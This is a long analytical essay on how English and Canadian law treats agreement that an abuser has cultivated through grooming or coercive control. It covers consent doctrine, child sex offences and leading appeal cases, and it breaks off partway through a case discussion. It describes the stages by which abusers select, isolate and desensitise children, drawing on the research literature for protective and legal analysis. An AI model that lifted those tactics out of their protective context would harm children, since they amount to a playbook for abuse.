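# Grooming and coercive control in law: when an abuser has cultivated the victim's consent

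## Consent in law and agreement that an abuser built up

Consent, in law, is agreement that makes lawful what would otherwise be a wrong. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult without it, for example, commits a battery. An abuser can bring about such agreement over time through grooming or coercive control. Grooming is conduct that wins a person's trust, dependence or compliance in order to abuse them. Coercive control, a term now closely tied to the work of the sociologist Evan Stark, is a pattern of conduct by which one person dominates another's daily life and narrows their freedom, with or without violence. A victim of either may agree sincerely. Such agreement can be called cultivated agreement, and judges, juries and legislators have to decide what legal effect it should have, given that the person who benefits from it spent months or years producing it.

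The Court of Appeal case *Watson v R* (2015) shows how much consent can affect a sentence. Nicholas Watson, who was nearly 52, began a sexual relationship with his 34-year-old biological daughter days after meeting her. He pleaded guilty to three counts of sex with an adult relative, an offence to which her consent was no defence, and received nine weeks in prison. A jury also convicted him of two rapes and two assaults by penetration, on dates when, according to the prosecution, she had not consented. He received ten years for those offences. The acts differed in other ways too, but much of the difference in sentence came from whether she had consented.

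For sexual offences in England and Wales, section 74 of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* provides that a person consents if he or she "agrees by choice, and has the freedom and capacity to make that choice". To prove rape, the prosecution must show that the complainant did not consent in this sense and that the defendant did not reasonably believe she did. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Rape and Sexual Offences*, prosecutors apply the definition in stages. They first consider whether the complainant had the capacity to choose, meaning the age and understanding to do so, and then whether she could choose freely, without constraint of any kind. If she had both capacity and freedom, they consider whether she did in fact agree by choice.

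Capacity is easier to assess than freedom under section 74 of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*. The official explanatory note gives age and mental disorder as reasons why a person might lack capacity, but it gives no such examples for freedom, which is the source of most of the difficulty with cultivated agreement. Section 74 governs only sexual offences. Gifts, contracts and transfers of property have their own rules, though judges applying them face much the same problem.

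### Reluctant consent and submission

People can consent to sex they do not want, for example out of kindness to a partner or to end an argument, and English judges treat this reluctant consent as consent. Submission, in which a person gives way without agreeing, is not consent. Judges have made this distinction since the nineteenth century but still find it hard to explain to juries.

In Watson's trial, the judge told the jury that consent could run from "willing enthusiasm to reluctant acquiescence". But his final direction on consent gave them only two options: either the complainant was freely consenting or she was "submitting to a demand that she felt unable to resist". The Court of Appeal held that this contrast misstated the law, because someone can give in to a demand that feels irresistible and still have had the freedom and capacity to choose. That would be reluctant consent. The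 meaning of "acquiescence" varies across these judgments. In grooming cases it usually means going along with something without freely agreeing to it, which is the more useful sense.

The appeal judges quashed all four convictions, mainly because of how the trial judge had dealt with text messages, with the misdirection as a supporting reason. Father and daughter had exchanged some 1,600 messages in about a month, and those sent before and after the alleged assaults of 2 June were affectionate and sexually eager. In her police interview, the daughter had described herself as a reluctant participant throughout. When defence counsel put the messages to her, she answered that it was not really her sending them and that she had been doing and saying what she thought he wanted. The prosecution presented her as an insecure woman whom he was manipulating. The appeal judges held that the trial judge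 should have explained to the jury why the messages mattered to the defence and what reasons the daughter might have had to lie. They did not decide whether her explanation of the messages was true.

Contrasting submission with free choice is not wrong in itself. Five years before Watson's appeal, the same court had found a rape conviction safe after the trial judge drew that contrast. According to *R v DANNY DOYLE* (2010), a case note from the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association, the jury could only have understood "submission" to mean the absence of free consent. The error in Watson's trial seems to have been the test attached to the word, since feeling unable to resist does not settle whether a person chose.

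A more recent jury direction nevertheless comes close to that test. In the Court of Appeal case *R v Lloyd Sands* (2026), the complainant had been in a relationship with the defendant for about three years and had premature twins with him. She said that he constantly pestered her for sex and got angry when she refused, and that she gave in to get it over with. He had also put an app on her phone that let him read her messages and track her location. The trial judge told the jury to look at the whole relationship and decide whether the defendant had "so worn down" the complainant that she submitted. If they were sure that she did not want the activity, and that his behaviour had left her feeling she had no alternative but to allow it, that was submission. If she was or might have been reluctant but did in fact agree, he was not guilty.

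It is not obvious how feeling that one has "no alternative" differs from feeling "unable to resist". One way to reconcile the two is to look at where the feeling came from. The jury in Sands had to trace it to the defendant's own conduct over time, whereas the wording in Watson did not include that requirement. This is an interpretation that no court has laid down. Neither passage carries great weight as authority. The judges in Watson remarked that they did not strictly need to deal with the consent direction. The judges in Sands called the direction appropriate, but nobody had challenged it and the appeal was about other matters.

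### Mara and Joel

Both of those complainants told the jury they had not wanted at least some of what happened. It is harder to question someone's agreement when they have no complaint about what happened.

In a hypothetical case, Mara is a healthy adult with a job, savings, friends and a flat she owns outright when she meets Joel. Over the next two years, he takes control of one part of her life after another. He offers to manage her accounts because money makes her anxious, and soon he decides what she spends. He is hurt when she goes out with friends and affectionate when she cancels, and eventually they stop inviting her. He also decides when she sleeps, what she eats and how she spends her weekends. He never threatens or hits her. After two years, she transfers the flat to him. She understands that it will be his, and he has not lied to her about it. She says that she wants to do this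 and that she is content.

In the UK Supreme Court case *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025), a woman had begun a relationship in 2011 when she was emotionally vulnerable but financially independent, with substantial savings and a mortgage-free home. Her partner persuaded her to exchange both for a property he was building. Her later dispute was with a mortgage lender, so the court considered what the lender ought to have suspected.

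### Threat, deception and incapacity

Lawyers have three familiar grounds for treating apparent consent as vitiated, meaning that it has no legal effect: the person who agreed was threatened, deceived, or incapable of deciding. None of these grounds applies to Mara's agreement.

Under section 75 of the 2003 Act, if the prosecution proves that the complainant suffered or feared violence and that the defendant knew it, the jury must presume that she did not consent, unless there is enough evidence to put the point in issue. The same rebuttable presumption applies where the defendant was unlawfully detaining her. Outside the criminal courts, a person can escape a contract made under duress. These rules all depend on identifiable pressure, and Joel applied none that a witness could point to. His wounded silences could be seen as a kind of threat, since they taught Mara that she would lose his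 affection if she displeased him. But a judge who accepted this would have trouble saying which couples were free of such threats, because nearly everyone in a close relationship runs that risk.

The law on deception is more relevant, because people who cultivate agreement often lie, but judges have applied it narrowly in sexual cases. Section 76 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 makes the absence of consent conclusive if the defendant deceived the complainant about the nature or purpose of the act, or impersonated someone she knew personally. Other deceptions fall under section 74 and count only if they are closely enough connected to the sexual activity itself. In *R v BVA* (2025), the Court of Appeal restated this test in the case of a man who had filmed himself touching a partner's breasts while she appeared to be asleep. She accepted that she might have agreed to the touching, but said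 she would never have agreed to being filmed. The court upheld his conviction for sexual assault because the filming started and stopped with the touching and was a central purpose of it.

The Court of Appeal repeated that a complainant's consent is not invalid merely because she would have refused had she known the truth. Earlier judges had held that a jury could find no consent where a man secretly went without the condom the complainant had insisted on, or where a young woman pretended to be a boy. They had held that a jury could not do so where a man lied about having had a vasectomy, or where a man did not disclose that he had HIV. In another case, an environmental activist had a relationship with a man who turned out to be an undercover police officer. The High Court upheld the decision not to prosecute him for rape because his false identity was part of the broad circumstances around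 the sex.

That line matters for cultivated agreement because the lies an abuser tells over two years tend to be about the relationship: that her friends dislike her, that nobody else would have her, that he alone can be trusted with money. These lies form the circumstances in which she later agrees, so under this test they will often not negate her consent. A civil judge considering the flat would take a wider view of deception and could ask whether any false statement had induced the transfer. Joel made no false statements, so even that wider test would not be met in his case.

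To assess capacity, judges look at whether the person could understand and decide. The Crown Prosecution Service reminds prosecutors that someone can lose that ability through drink well before passing out, and a child or a person with a mental disorder may never have had it. Mara is sober, adult and well, and could explain the transfer. English judges have not extended incapacity to cover judgement impaired by a relationship like her two years with Joel, even on much stronger facts. In *R v Stuart Allen Gray* (2025), a man had groomed a girl from her early teens until she believed she was an angel under his protection. The Court of Appeal treated the issue as her freedom to choose, and expressly not her capacity.

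A court can usually test all three grounds by asking whether, at the moment of agreement, she was afraid, misled by him about what she was agreeing to, or unfit to decide. If something is wrong with Mara's agreement, the cause lies in the two years before it, and a court that looks only at the day itself may find nothing wrong.

There is a serious case for upholding Mara's agreement. Partners often shape each other's wishes. They pool their money, drop old friends, adopt each other's habits and sometimes give each other houses. Mara is entitled to be generous, even unwisely. A judge who overrode her would be telling a sane adult that she did not know what she wanted, and the only proof would be that someone had influenced her, which is true of everyone. Any rule that applies to Joel therefore needs a way to distinguish him from an ordinary devoted partner whose advice Mara took.

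### Four legal responses

English law has four ways of dealing with agreement that an abuser has cultivated. The first is a status rule, which makes agreement irrelevant because of who the parties are, as when one is under 16, or is under 18 and the other holds a position of trust over them. The second is to treat the agreement as doubtful evidence, so that a jury hears both what the person said and how the relationship developed, and decides whether the consent was real. The third is to punish the pattern of behaviour that produced the agreement, rather than a single act, through a course-of-conduct offence. The fourth is to set the transaction aside, chiefly under the civil doctrine of undue influence, which applies when one party procured it through improper influence over the other.

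Prosecutors can combine the first three against one defendant. Gray pleaded guilty to sexual activity with a child, for which the girl's agreement was no defence. The jury then convicted him of raping her after she had turned 16 and of controlling or coercive behaviour in the same relationship. On the rape charge, the jury had to decide whether her apparent consent was genuine.

Mara has fewer options. No status rule protects a healthy adult from her own partner. The second response, in its criminal form, applies to sexual offences, so it would be relevant only if a prosecutor alleged that she had not truly consented to sex with Joel. A conviction for the pattern of control might punish him, but would not by itself return the flat. To recover it, she would have to want it back and bring a claim in the civil courts.

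## How children are groomed, and the statutes that disregard their agreement

Children have a protection that Mara lacks. When an adult has sex with a 15-year-old, a status rule lets an English court convict him without asking whether she agreed or how he won her agreement. Parliament wrote such rules for all children, groomed or not, but they matter most in grooming cases, because a child whom an adult has spent a year befriending may sincerely agree and may defend him to the police.

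### The stages of grooming

Psychologists have proposed many models of grooming but have not agreed on a definition. One of the most fully developed is the Sexual Grooming Model, which describes abuse that begins in person rather than online. *Validation of the Sexual Grooming Model of Child Sexual Abusers* (Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor, 2020) divides the process into five stages.

The abuser begins by selecting a victim. He tends to look for a child who is lonely, troubled, lacking confidence or used to trusting adults. He may also choose a child because the parents are distant or rarely around, or because a single mother seems to want a father figure for her son.

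He then has to gain access to the child and isolate her from other people. Some abusers join organisations that work with children, and others make friends with the parents. The abuser then arranges activities without other adults, such as outings and overnight stays, and draws the child away from her friends and relatives. An abusive parent can skip most of this because he already lives with the child.

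In the third stage he develops her trust. He gives her attention, compliments and treats, and lets her know she is his favourite. He may give older children alcohol or drugs. He also seeks the trust of the adults around the child, since people who see him as a respected member of the community are less likely to suspect him. Researchers call this familial grooming when he targets the child's carers, and institutional grooming when he targets a school or youth organisation.

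The abuser then desensitises the child by introducing sexual subjects through jokes, questions or pornography, and by moving from touch that seems innocent, such as hugging or tickling, to increasingly sexual touch. Each step goes only a little further than the last, so the child has no obvious point at which to object.

Once the abuse has begun, the abuser wants it to continue and the child to stay silent. He asks her to keep secrets, tells her he loves her and rewards her. He may persuade her that what happened was normal or was her own doing, or warn that her family will break up. This maintenance stage was added to the grooming model in 2020, which had four stages in 2017, as Winters and Jeglic (2021) recounted in *The Sexual Grooming Scale–Victim Version*.

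The stages do not follow a fixed order. An abuser may work on two at once, or go back to winning trust when the child resists. Many abusers do not groom at all. Winters and colleagues cited estimates, from studies published in 1978 and 1998, that between 30 and 45 per cent do, but warned that the true figure is hard to establish because grooming looks so much like normal contact between adults and children.

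### Evidence for the model

To test the model, Winters and colleagues selected 51 articles and books on grooming from 1,363 search results and drew from them a list of 77 possible grooming behaviours. They then invited people who had written on the subject to rate the relevance of the model's five stages and the 77 behaviours. Of the 44 they could reach, 18 took part. A stage or behaviour stayed in the model if at least 14 of the 18 rated it relevant or very relevant. All five stages met that threshold, with 16 or 17 votes each, as did 42 of the behaviours.

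The votes show that grooming bears little resemblance to coercion in the ordinary sense. All 18 experts considered it relevant to grooming when an abuser manipulates the family to reach the child, gradually increases sexual touch, is affectionate, gives the child attention, or tells her after the abuse that she is loved or special. Only three thought physical force was relevant, and only two thought being mean or rude to the child was. The legal grounds of violence and threat therefore do not cover most of what a groomer does, including several things that good parents do every day.

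Agreement among experts is modest evidence. The panel came from the same literature as the list, so its members may simply have recognised one another's ideas. The researchers acknowledged this risk but replied that experts who merely endorsed familiar items would not have rejected nearly half of them. The rejections do show that the experts distinguished between behaviours, but not that abusers do the 42 things more often than other adults do. The researchers accepted that they had not yet tested the model on actual cases, and that it remained unclear how to tell these behaviours from innocent contact.

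Winters and Jeglic later turned the model into a questionnaire and piloted it with 115 adult victims of child sexual abuse, and they thought the results supported its use. In *An Analysis of Sexual Grooming in Cases of Child Sexual Abuse*, 24 adults whose abusers had been educators frequently reported behaviours from every stage. Because both studies surveyed only people who had been abused, they confirm that abusers do these things but cannot show how many harmless adults do them too.

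Other experiments suggest that people recognise grooming mainly after the event. In *Stages of Sexual Grooming*, Winters and Jeglic (2016) randomly assigned participants to read one of six short descriptions of stages in the process, then rate how likely it was that the adult described was a child molester and would commit abuse. The ratings did not differ between the six groups. The descriptions could also have been too brief or too similar to produce a difference, and the researchers concluded only that people may be unable to identify grooming in advance.

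Winters and Jeglic also studied hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, once an outcome is known, that one would have seen it coming. According to a summary of that work by Winters and colleagues, people who learned that someone had committed a sexual offence overestimated how likely they would have been to predict it from the earlier grooming. At trial, this bias may lead jurors to blame a mother for missing signs that almost nobody would have noticed. It may also lead them to read a sinister purpose into a defendant's ordinary kindness because they interpret it in light of the charge.

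In 2014, two other psychologists, Bennett and O'Donohue, made the more basic objection that researchers cannot measure grooming until they agree on what it is. The objection also matters in court. If any kindness counts as grooming whenever abuse follows, an expert witness who points to grooming as evidence of abuse is using circular reasoning.

Winters and her colleagues responded with the model and the questionnaire, and then with a definition based on the model in *Toward a Universal Definition of Child Sexual Grooming* (2021). This meets part of the objection, since different researchers can now check the same list of behaviours. The harder part is that a groomer differs from an affectionate adult in his purpose, which an observer has to infer. *Identification of Red Flag Child Sexual Grooming Behaviors* summarises the stages with the abuser "deceptively developing trust", a phrase that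 without "deceptively" could also describe an affectionate adult. Winters and colleagues' recommendation to look for clusters of the behaviours, or for very frequent or severe ones, before becoming suspicious is sensible advice for parents but falls well short of a test for criminal conviction.

### Offences that punish preparation

Legislators want the police to be able to act before anyone abuses a child, but they cannot make it a crime to give a lonely boy a lift home. English law therefore requires proof of a sexual purpose or intention, together with some outward act.

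Section 15 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 is headed "Meeting a child following sexual grooming etc." but does not define grooming. It applies to an adult who has met or communicated with a child under 16 at least once. He commits the offence if he then meets the child, or arranges or sets out to do so, intending to commit a sexual offence during or after the meeting. The prosecution must also prove that he did not reasonably believe the child was 16 or over. Parliament originally required two earlier contacts but reduced this to one in 2015. The maximum sentence is ten years.

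The earlier contact need not be sexual, so months of talk about school and football can count. The child's willingness is no defence. Under section 15, her own journey to meet him can complete the offence, even if she is a 14-year-old who crosses the country because she loves him.

Section 15A, in force since 2017, applies earlier in the process and requires no plan to meet. An adult commits this offence by sending a child under 16, for sexual gratification, a sexual communication or one meant to encourage a sexual reply. The maximum sentence is two years. Section 12 covers another way of desensitising a child. Under it, an adult commits an offence by causing a child, again for sexual gratification, to watch a sexual act or look at an image of one. In *R v Abdullahi* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that the gratification need not be immediate, so the section covers a man who shows pornography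 to a child to make later abuse easier.

Canada's luring offence, in section 172.1 of its Criminal Code, covers earlier conduct than section 15 or section 15A. A person commits it by communicating electronically with someone he knows or believes to be under the relevant age, for the purpose of facilitating a listed sexual offence. In *R v Legare* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada held that facilitating includes grooming, meaning lowering a young person's inhibitions so that an offence becomes easier or more probable. The messages need not be explicit. The court recognised that abusers often begin with harmless subjects such as the child's home life and interests, which closely matches the trust-building stage of the model. Canadian prosecutors can bring charges at that stage if they can prove the purpose.

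The Canadian offence covers only telecommunication. By 2017, according to Winters and colleagues, 63 countries had grooming laws that dealt solely with soliciting children online. One likely reason for this limit is that online messages leave a record from which a jury can infer purpose, unlike a coach's conversations in a car. Section 15 does cover a relationship that began face to face, but the prosecution still has to prove what the adult intended when he met the child or set out to do so.

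No offence covers the selection of a victim, which takes place in the abuser's mind. Employers can use criminal record checks to make it harder for abusers to reach children. In its factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the government promises enhanced checks for people in supervised roles.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* addresses the silence that abusers maintain. Adults in England who work with children in certain roles will have to tell the police or the local authority when they have reason to suspect a child sex offence. Anyone who tries to stop them from reporting will face up to seven years in prison. The Act also abolishes the time limits on civil claims for injuries caused by child sexual abuse, including past abuse, which matters to people who took decades to speak. A court can still dismiss such a claim if the defendant shows that a fair hearing is impossible.

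The reporting duty in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* depends on fairly plain evidence. It has only five triggers, which cover witnessing an offence, hearing something from a child or a suspected abuser that would make a reasonable colleague suspicious, and coming across certain images or recordings. The Act will not require a teacher to report if she has noticed only presents, favouritism and many lifts home, though she may well have duties under her school's safeguarding policy. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Offences against Children* (2026), a Home Office minister expected the duty to begin no earlier than twelve months after Royal Assent, so not before the end of April 2027.

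### Age and positions of trust

If the preparation succeeds and sexual activity follows, the status rules apply. English law sets three age bands.

Under section 5 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, penetrating a child under 13 with the penis is rape, whatever the child said or wanted. The prosecution has to prove that the penetration was intentional and that the child was under 13. Believing that the child was 13 or older is no defence, however reasonable the belief.

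When the child is 13, 14 or 15, an adult is usually charged with sexual activity with a child, under section 9. The child's agreement is again no defence, but the prosecution must prove that the adult did not reasonably believe the child was 16 or over. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

A person can consent to sex with most people at 16, but sections 16 to 19 make an exception for adults in a position of trust over someone under 18. Sections 21 and 22 define these positions mainly by the place where the adult looks after young people, such as a school, a hospital, a children's home or a place of detention. Section 22A, added in 2022, extends the rule to adults who regularly coach, teach, train, supervise or instruct the young person in a sport or a religion. The maximum sentence for having sex with the young person is five years.

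The position-of-trust offences are easiest to understand through the grooming model. A school gives a teacher daily access to children, time alone with some of them and a reputation that parents rely on. A teacher who grooms a pupil can therefore skip much of what an outsider would have to do before the desensitisation stage. The pupil may also depend on him for marks, references or a place in the team. Parliament treated the position itself as reason enough to disregard the pupil's agreement, without requiring proof that the teacher had exploited these advantages.

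A list of positions is easy to apply but leaves gaps. A private music teacher who gives weekly lessons in a 16-year-old's home will generally fall outside it, while a tennis coach falls inside. Section 153 of Canada's Criminal Code uses a more open test for 16- and 17-year-olds. It covers positions of trust or authority, relationships of dependency, and any relationship that is "exploitative" of the young person. A judge can infer exploitation from the young person's age, the age gap, how the relationship developed and the older person's control or influence. The music teacher could be convicted under that test. But he would have less warning of what was illegal, and the young person might have to give evidence about the whole relationship, which the English list largely avoids.

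### The gap for 13- to 15-year-olds

Section 9 makes the agreement of children aged 13 to 15 legally irrelevant, but in practice their agreement continued to influence what happened to the men who abused them.

Baroness Casey, a member of the House of Lords, reviewed the evidence on grooming gangs at the government's request. She reported in her *National Audit on Group-based Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2025) that prosecutors had in some cases dropped charges, or replaced rape with a less serious charge, because a child of 13 to 15 had seemed to be in love with the man or to have consented. A peer made the same complaint in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), and added that defendants had escaped by claiming they thought the child was 16, perhaps because of her behaviour or fake identification.

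A man who had sex with a 12-year-old girl committed rape whether or not she consented. If the girl was 13, a prosecutor who wanted to charge rape had to use the general offence in section 1, which requires proof that she did not consent. The alternative was section 9, where consent did not matter but the maximum sentence was lower and the offence was not called rape. The more thoroughly a man had groomed a girl, the more likely she was to tell the police that she loved him, which made rape hard to prove. Charging the lesser offence instead could look like an official finding that she had consented.

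Casey recommended a mandatory charge of rape for adults who penetrate a child under 16. She accepted that the existing law had legitimate aims, such as sparing teenagers in relationships with each other and people who had made a reasonable mistake about age. But she objected that much older men who had groomed children were benefiting from that law.

### The new offences and the grooming factor

The government's factsheet presents the new child rape offences in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* as its response to that recommendation. Section 81 adds three offences against children under 16 to the Sexual Offences Act 2003: rape (section 8A), sexual penetration with any part of the body or an object (section 8B), and causing or inciting a child to take part in penetrative activity (section 8C). Only someone aged 18 or over can commit them. None has a consent element, and each carries a maximum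 sentence of life imprisonment.

The main offences now compare as follows.

| Offence in the Sexual Offences Act 2003 | Younger person | Defendant | Does agreement matter? | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rape (section 1) | Any age | Any age | Yes, the prosecution must prove there was no consent | Life |
| Rape of a child under 13 (section 5) | Under 13 | Any age | No | Life |
| Rape of a child under 16 (section 8A, awaiting commencement) | Under 16 | 18 or over | No | Life |
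| Sexual activity with a child (section 9) | Under 16 | 18 or over | No | 14 years |
| Child sex offence by a young person (section 13) | Under 16 | Under 18 | No | 5 years |
| Sexual activity in a position of trust (section 16) | Under 18 | 18 or over, in a position of trust | No | 5 years |

Under section 8A, whether the offence is called rape no longer depends on whether the child agreed. A prosecutor will be able to charge rape of a 14-year-old without proving anything about what she wanted, and a defence lawyer will have much less reason to ask her about it. At sentencing, the defendant may still try to rely on her apparent willingness, since the judge has to consider all the circumstances.

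Section 81 changes less than some of its supporters suggested. The peer quoted by Parallel Parliament told the Lords that the clauses would remove the loopholes about apparent consent and age, but the section as enacted removes only the one about consent. If the child is 13 or over, the prosecution must still prove that the defendant did not reasonably believe she was 16 or over, so a man who was shown fake identification can still argue that he reasonably believed it.

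Section 81 does not make the rape charge mandatory either. The same peer opposed an amendment that would have required it for every act of intercourse with a child under 16, arguing that it would create extra matters to prove beyond reasonable doubt and might let guilty men go free. This concern has some merit, because a rape charge under section 8A requires proof of penetration with the penis, whereas the more general offence in section 9 covers any sexual touching. If a child's account of the act is unclear, a prosecutor may have a better chance of conviction under section 9. But leaving the choice to prosecutors also allows the habit that Casey criticised to continue, and it will take several years of charging figures to tell whether they have abandoned it.

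Prosecutors cannot yet use section 81. The August 2026 text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* marks it as prospective, and under section 255, ministers must make regulations to start any provision that has no start date of its own. Mondaq's *Crime And Police Act 2026* (2026) describes regulations made on 2 September that set a date for the first six sections, on antisocial behaviour. In November, Powell's *MOJ circular* reported a Ministry of Justice circular announcing the start of sections 104, 105, 107 and 137, on child abduction and pornography. Neither announcement mentions section 81, so the new rape offence still appears to have no start date. It will not apply retrospectively when it begins.

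Since 29 June 2026, section 83 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has required a judge sentencing an adult for a listed child sex offence to treat grooming as an aggravating factor and say so in open court. The rule applies to anyone convicted on or after that date, even if the offence was committed years earlier. Sentencing guidelines already included grooming as a consideration for several of these offences. Section 83 imposes a statutory duty and covers a longer list, which includes rape and other general sexual offences where the victim was under 18.

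To account for abuse by groups, the provision also allows grooming to aggravate a sentence when someone else did it, if the offender knew about it or could reasonably be expected to have known. The groomed child need not be the victim. If a man befriends one girl and persuades her to bring a friend, whom he then abuses, the grooming of the first girl aggravates the offence against the second.

Section 83 does not define grooming, however, and English judges have said that the word has no technical legal meaning. Bennett and O'Donohue's objection therefore applies to sentencing too. The judge considers the question after the offender has been convicted, when hindsight makes earlier kindness look like preparation. The danger is reduced because a judge must be sure of any disputed fact that would increase the sentence, and because there is usually less doubt about what the presents were for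 once the offence is proved. The section gives no guidance on hard cases, such as a coach who was sincerely generous to a teenager for two years and then abused her on a sudden impulse.

### Harmless relationships and small age gaps

A fixed age limit can criminalise couples who are doing each other no harm. In *R v G* (2008), a 15-year-old boy pleaded guilty to raping a 12-year-old girl under section 5, on the basis that she had agreed to sex and told him she was 15. The Court of Appeal replaced his sentence of twelve months' detention with a conditional discharge, so he received no immediate punishment for an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The House of Lords later upheld the conviction.

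The new offences avoid that result for teenagers with partners of 13 or over, because only an adult can commit them. A 17-year-old who has sex with a willing 15-year-old still breaks the law, but he commits the section 13 offence, with its five-year maximum. The European Convention restricts discrimination on grounds such as age, so the Home Office and Ministry of Justice had to justify treating him so differently from an 18-year-old in their *Crime and Policing Bill European Convention on Human Rights Fifth Supplementary Memorandum* (2026). They argued that penetrative sex with an adult carries a significant risk of harm to any child under 16, whatever the circumstances. They considered sex with another teenager harmful too, but probably less so because the age gap is smaller.

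This is true in general, but not when the defendant is close to 18. A boy of almost 18 whose girlfriend has just turned 13 is nearly five years older than she is, and he faces at most five years in prison under section 13. If he has just turned 18 and she is almost 16, the gap is little more than two years, yet under section 8A he is guilty of rape and liable to life imprisonment. If a larger age gap makes a relationship more harmful, the law punishes the less harmful relationship far more severely.

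The departments answer that the judge can take all the circumstances into account when passing sentence. That can affect the sentence, but the young man will still have a conviction for raping a child. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice also confirmed that the new offences bring notification requirements, under which sex offenders have to register their details with the police. His best protection is a prosecutor's decision not to charge him, or to charge him under section 9, and he has no right to either.

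Canadian law lets a 14- or 15-year-old consent to sex with someone less than five years older, and a 12- or 13-year-old with someone less than two years older. Neither rule applies if the older person is in a position of trust or authority, if the younger person depends on them, or if the relationship is exploitative. An 18-year-old who has sex with his 15-year-old girlfriend would ordinarily be safe from prosecution.

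An exception of this kind can make grooming harder to prosecute. A 19-year-old who sets out to groom a 15-year-old, perhaps on behalf of older men, falls within the five-year gap. To convict him, a Canadian prosecutor has to prove a fact that disqualifies him from the exception or show that the girl did not consent, and so has to examine how the relationship developed. The defence can then ask her about her feelings for him. English law avoids those questions by treating him the same as a devoted boyfriend of his age. Which rule is better depends largely on how many groomers and how many boyfriends there are in this age range, and on how far prosecutors can be trusted to tell them apart before charging anyone.

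The reporting duty in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes some allowance for teenagers. Under section 88, one of several exceptions concerning children, a professional need not report sexual activity if she reasonably believes that everyone involved was a child aged 13 or over, and is satisfied that they consented and that reporting would be inappropriate considering the risk of harm. The section defines consent in the same words as section 74, including that the person must be free to choose. A school nurse may therefore have to decide whether a 14-year-old was free to refuse her 16-year-old boyfriend. Parliament evidently thought that a 14-year-old's agreement can mean something, even though it is no defence for the boyfriend.

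That exception ends when the boyfriend turns 18. It also affects only the duty to report, so it does not make the relationship lawful. Two 15-year-olds who have sex still both commit an offence, and rely on the Crown Prosecution Service's policy that children of similar age should very rarely be charged for sex they both freely agreed to. This is uncomfortable, because the law makes offenders of people whom nobody intends to prosecute. Its advantage is that when one of the two was exploiting the other, a prosecutor can act without having to prove that the agreement was not genuine.

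Age limits also miss harm just beyond them. A man who befriends a girl of 14 and waits until she is 16 commits neither the section 9 offence nor the new child rape offence by having sex with her. Unless he is in a position of trust or a member of her family, her agreement counts from her 16th birthday, even though he spent two years producing it. If the prosecution charges him with rape, it must prove that she did not consent, as it had to in Gray's case for everything after the girl turned 16.

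## How courts weigh a groomed person's statement that they consented

When the prosecution has to prove that a groomed complainant did not consent, she may tell the jury that she did.

When there is evidence that the complainant said they consented, the defence lawyer will usually make a submission of no case to answer. This asks the judge to stop the trial after the prosecution has called its witnesses, because no properly directed jury could convict. If the judge refuses and the jury convicts, the defendant can appeal against the refusal. Most of the leading judgments come from such appeals, so the appeal judges decided whether a jury could reasonably find that the complainant had not consented, without deciding for themselves whether the complainant had.

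### Seduction and grooming

In the Court of Appeal case *Regina v Sean Robinson* (2011), the defendant began a relationship with a woman in the mid-1990s and grew close to her daughter. The daughter said he praised her looks, held her hand, showed her pornographic films and had sex with her from when she was 12. The law did not yet treat all sex with a child under 13 as rape, so the prosecution had to prove that she had not consented, even for the period when she was 12.

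In her police interview, the complainant remembered "half-heartedly saying no" while Robinson persuaded her. Other passages made clear that she had been infatuated with him. When the trial judge asked about the first time, she said she had not asked him to stop or made it plain that she did not want it. Robinson's counsel argued that she was a bright, mature girl who understood what sex was, and that the jury had no evidence from which to infer a lack of consent.

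The Court of Appeal rejected that argument, but it also did not accept that grooming alone proves a lack of consent. Lord Justice Elias observed that many seducers succeed through gifts, insincere compliments and false promises, and that their success does not show a lack of consent. He thought this would often be true even when the complainant was under age. The jury could convict Robinson because, besides the grooming, the girl was young enough that she might not have understood the full significance of what she was doing, and her evidence suggested that she had gone along with the sex rather than positively agreed to it.

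The jury convicted Robinson of raping the complainant once when she was 12 and repeatedly when she was 13, but acquitted him of raping her at 14. The trial judge had told the jury that a lack of consent would be harder to find as she grew older, and the appeal judges took the acquittal as a sign that the jury had understood this. Age cannot be the whole explanation, because the jury also acquitted him of raping her repeatedly at 12.

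Robinson's counsel also asked whether the trial judge could still have left the issue of consent to the jury because of the grooming if the girl had positively asserted that she was consenting. The appeal judges did not answer this question directly.

### Compliance without consent

The prosecution's case in *R v Ali and Ashraf* (2015) was that a group of men had targeted girls and groomed them until they became sexually compliant. The defence pointed to clear evidence that the girls had agreed. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Fulford accepted that grooming does not necessarily vitiate consent, but said it can make a young person so dependent on her abusers that she submits because of that dependence. He said it can also leave her confused about the difference between acquiescing and agreeing, or unaware that there is one.

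If the abuser has distorted the victim's understanding of what happened, her later statement to a jury that she consented may be a product of the same grooming as her compliance. Fulford therefore held that the prosecution need not call her to say that she did not consent. The jury would usually decide whether a vulnerable or immature person who had allegedly been groomed gave real consent, unless the evidence clearly showed that she did.

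The principle in *Ali and Ashraf* concerns evidence and does not change the definition of consent. Jurors who are sure that a man groomed a girl must still acquit him of rape if they think she may have genuinely agreed. Under a status rule, her agreement would be irrelevant once the prosecution proved the grooming.

The Crown Prosecution Service draws on the judgment in its guidance on child exploitation cases. Prosecutors are to consider factors including the complainant's age and maturity compared with the suspect's, the history of their relationship, other vulnerabilities such as a learning disability, and whether drink, drugs, violence or emotional control were involved. The guidance also lists gifts, attention and a more exciting way of life, but these are common in ordinary courtship, so a prosecutor can learn little from any one of them alone.

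### "It was all consensual"

The situation Robinson's counsel had imagined arose in *Regina v David Taylor* (Court of Appeal, 2022). Taylor was a teacher, and later deputy head, at a boarding school for children with behavioural problems. The complainant had seen a psychiatrist since she was 6 and arrived at the school at 8. Staff usually kissed the girls goodnight, and when she was about 14, Taylor began kissing her with his tongue when he did this. Later he summoned her to his classroom outside school hours and touched her sexually. He then had intercourse with her at least ten times, in a classroom or at his home, until she left the school at 16.

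She was 42 when she described this in a recorded interview. "It was all consensual," she said, adding that she had been young and it should not have happened, but that she had never said no to him. She told the jury that she was still not making a complaint, because she had said yes and known what she was doing. The prosecution argued that she believed she had consented but was mistaken. Taylor denied that any sexual activity took place, so he offered no account of how she had come to agree. The jury convicted him of raping her, and of sexual offences against two other girls.

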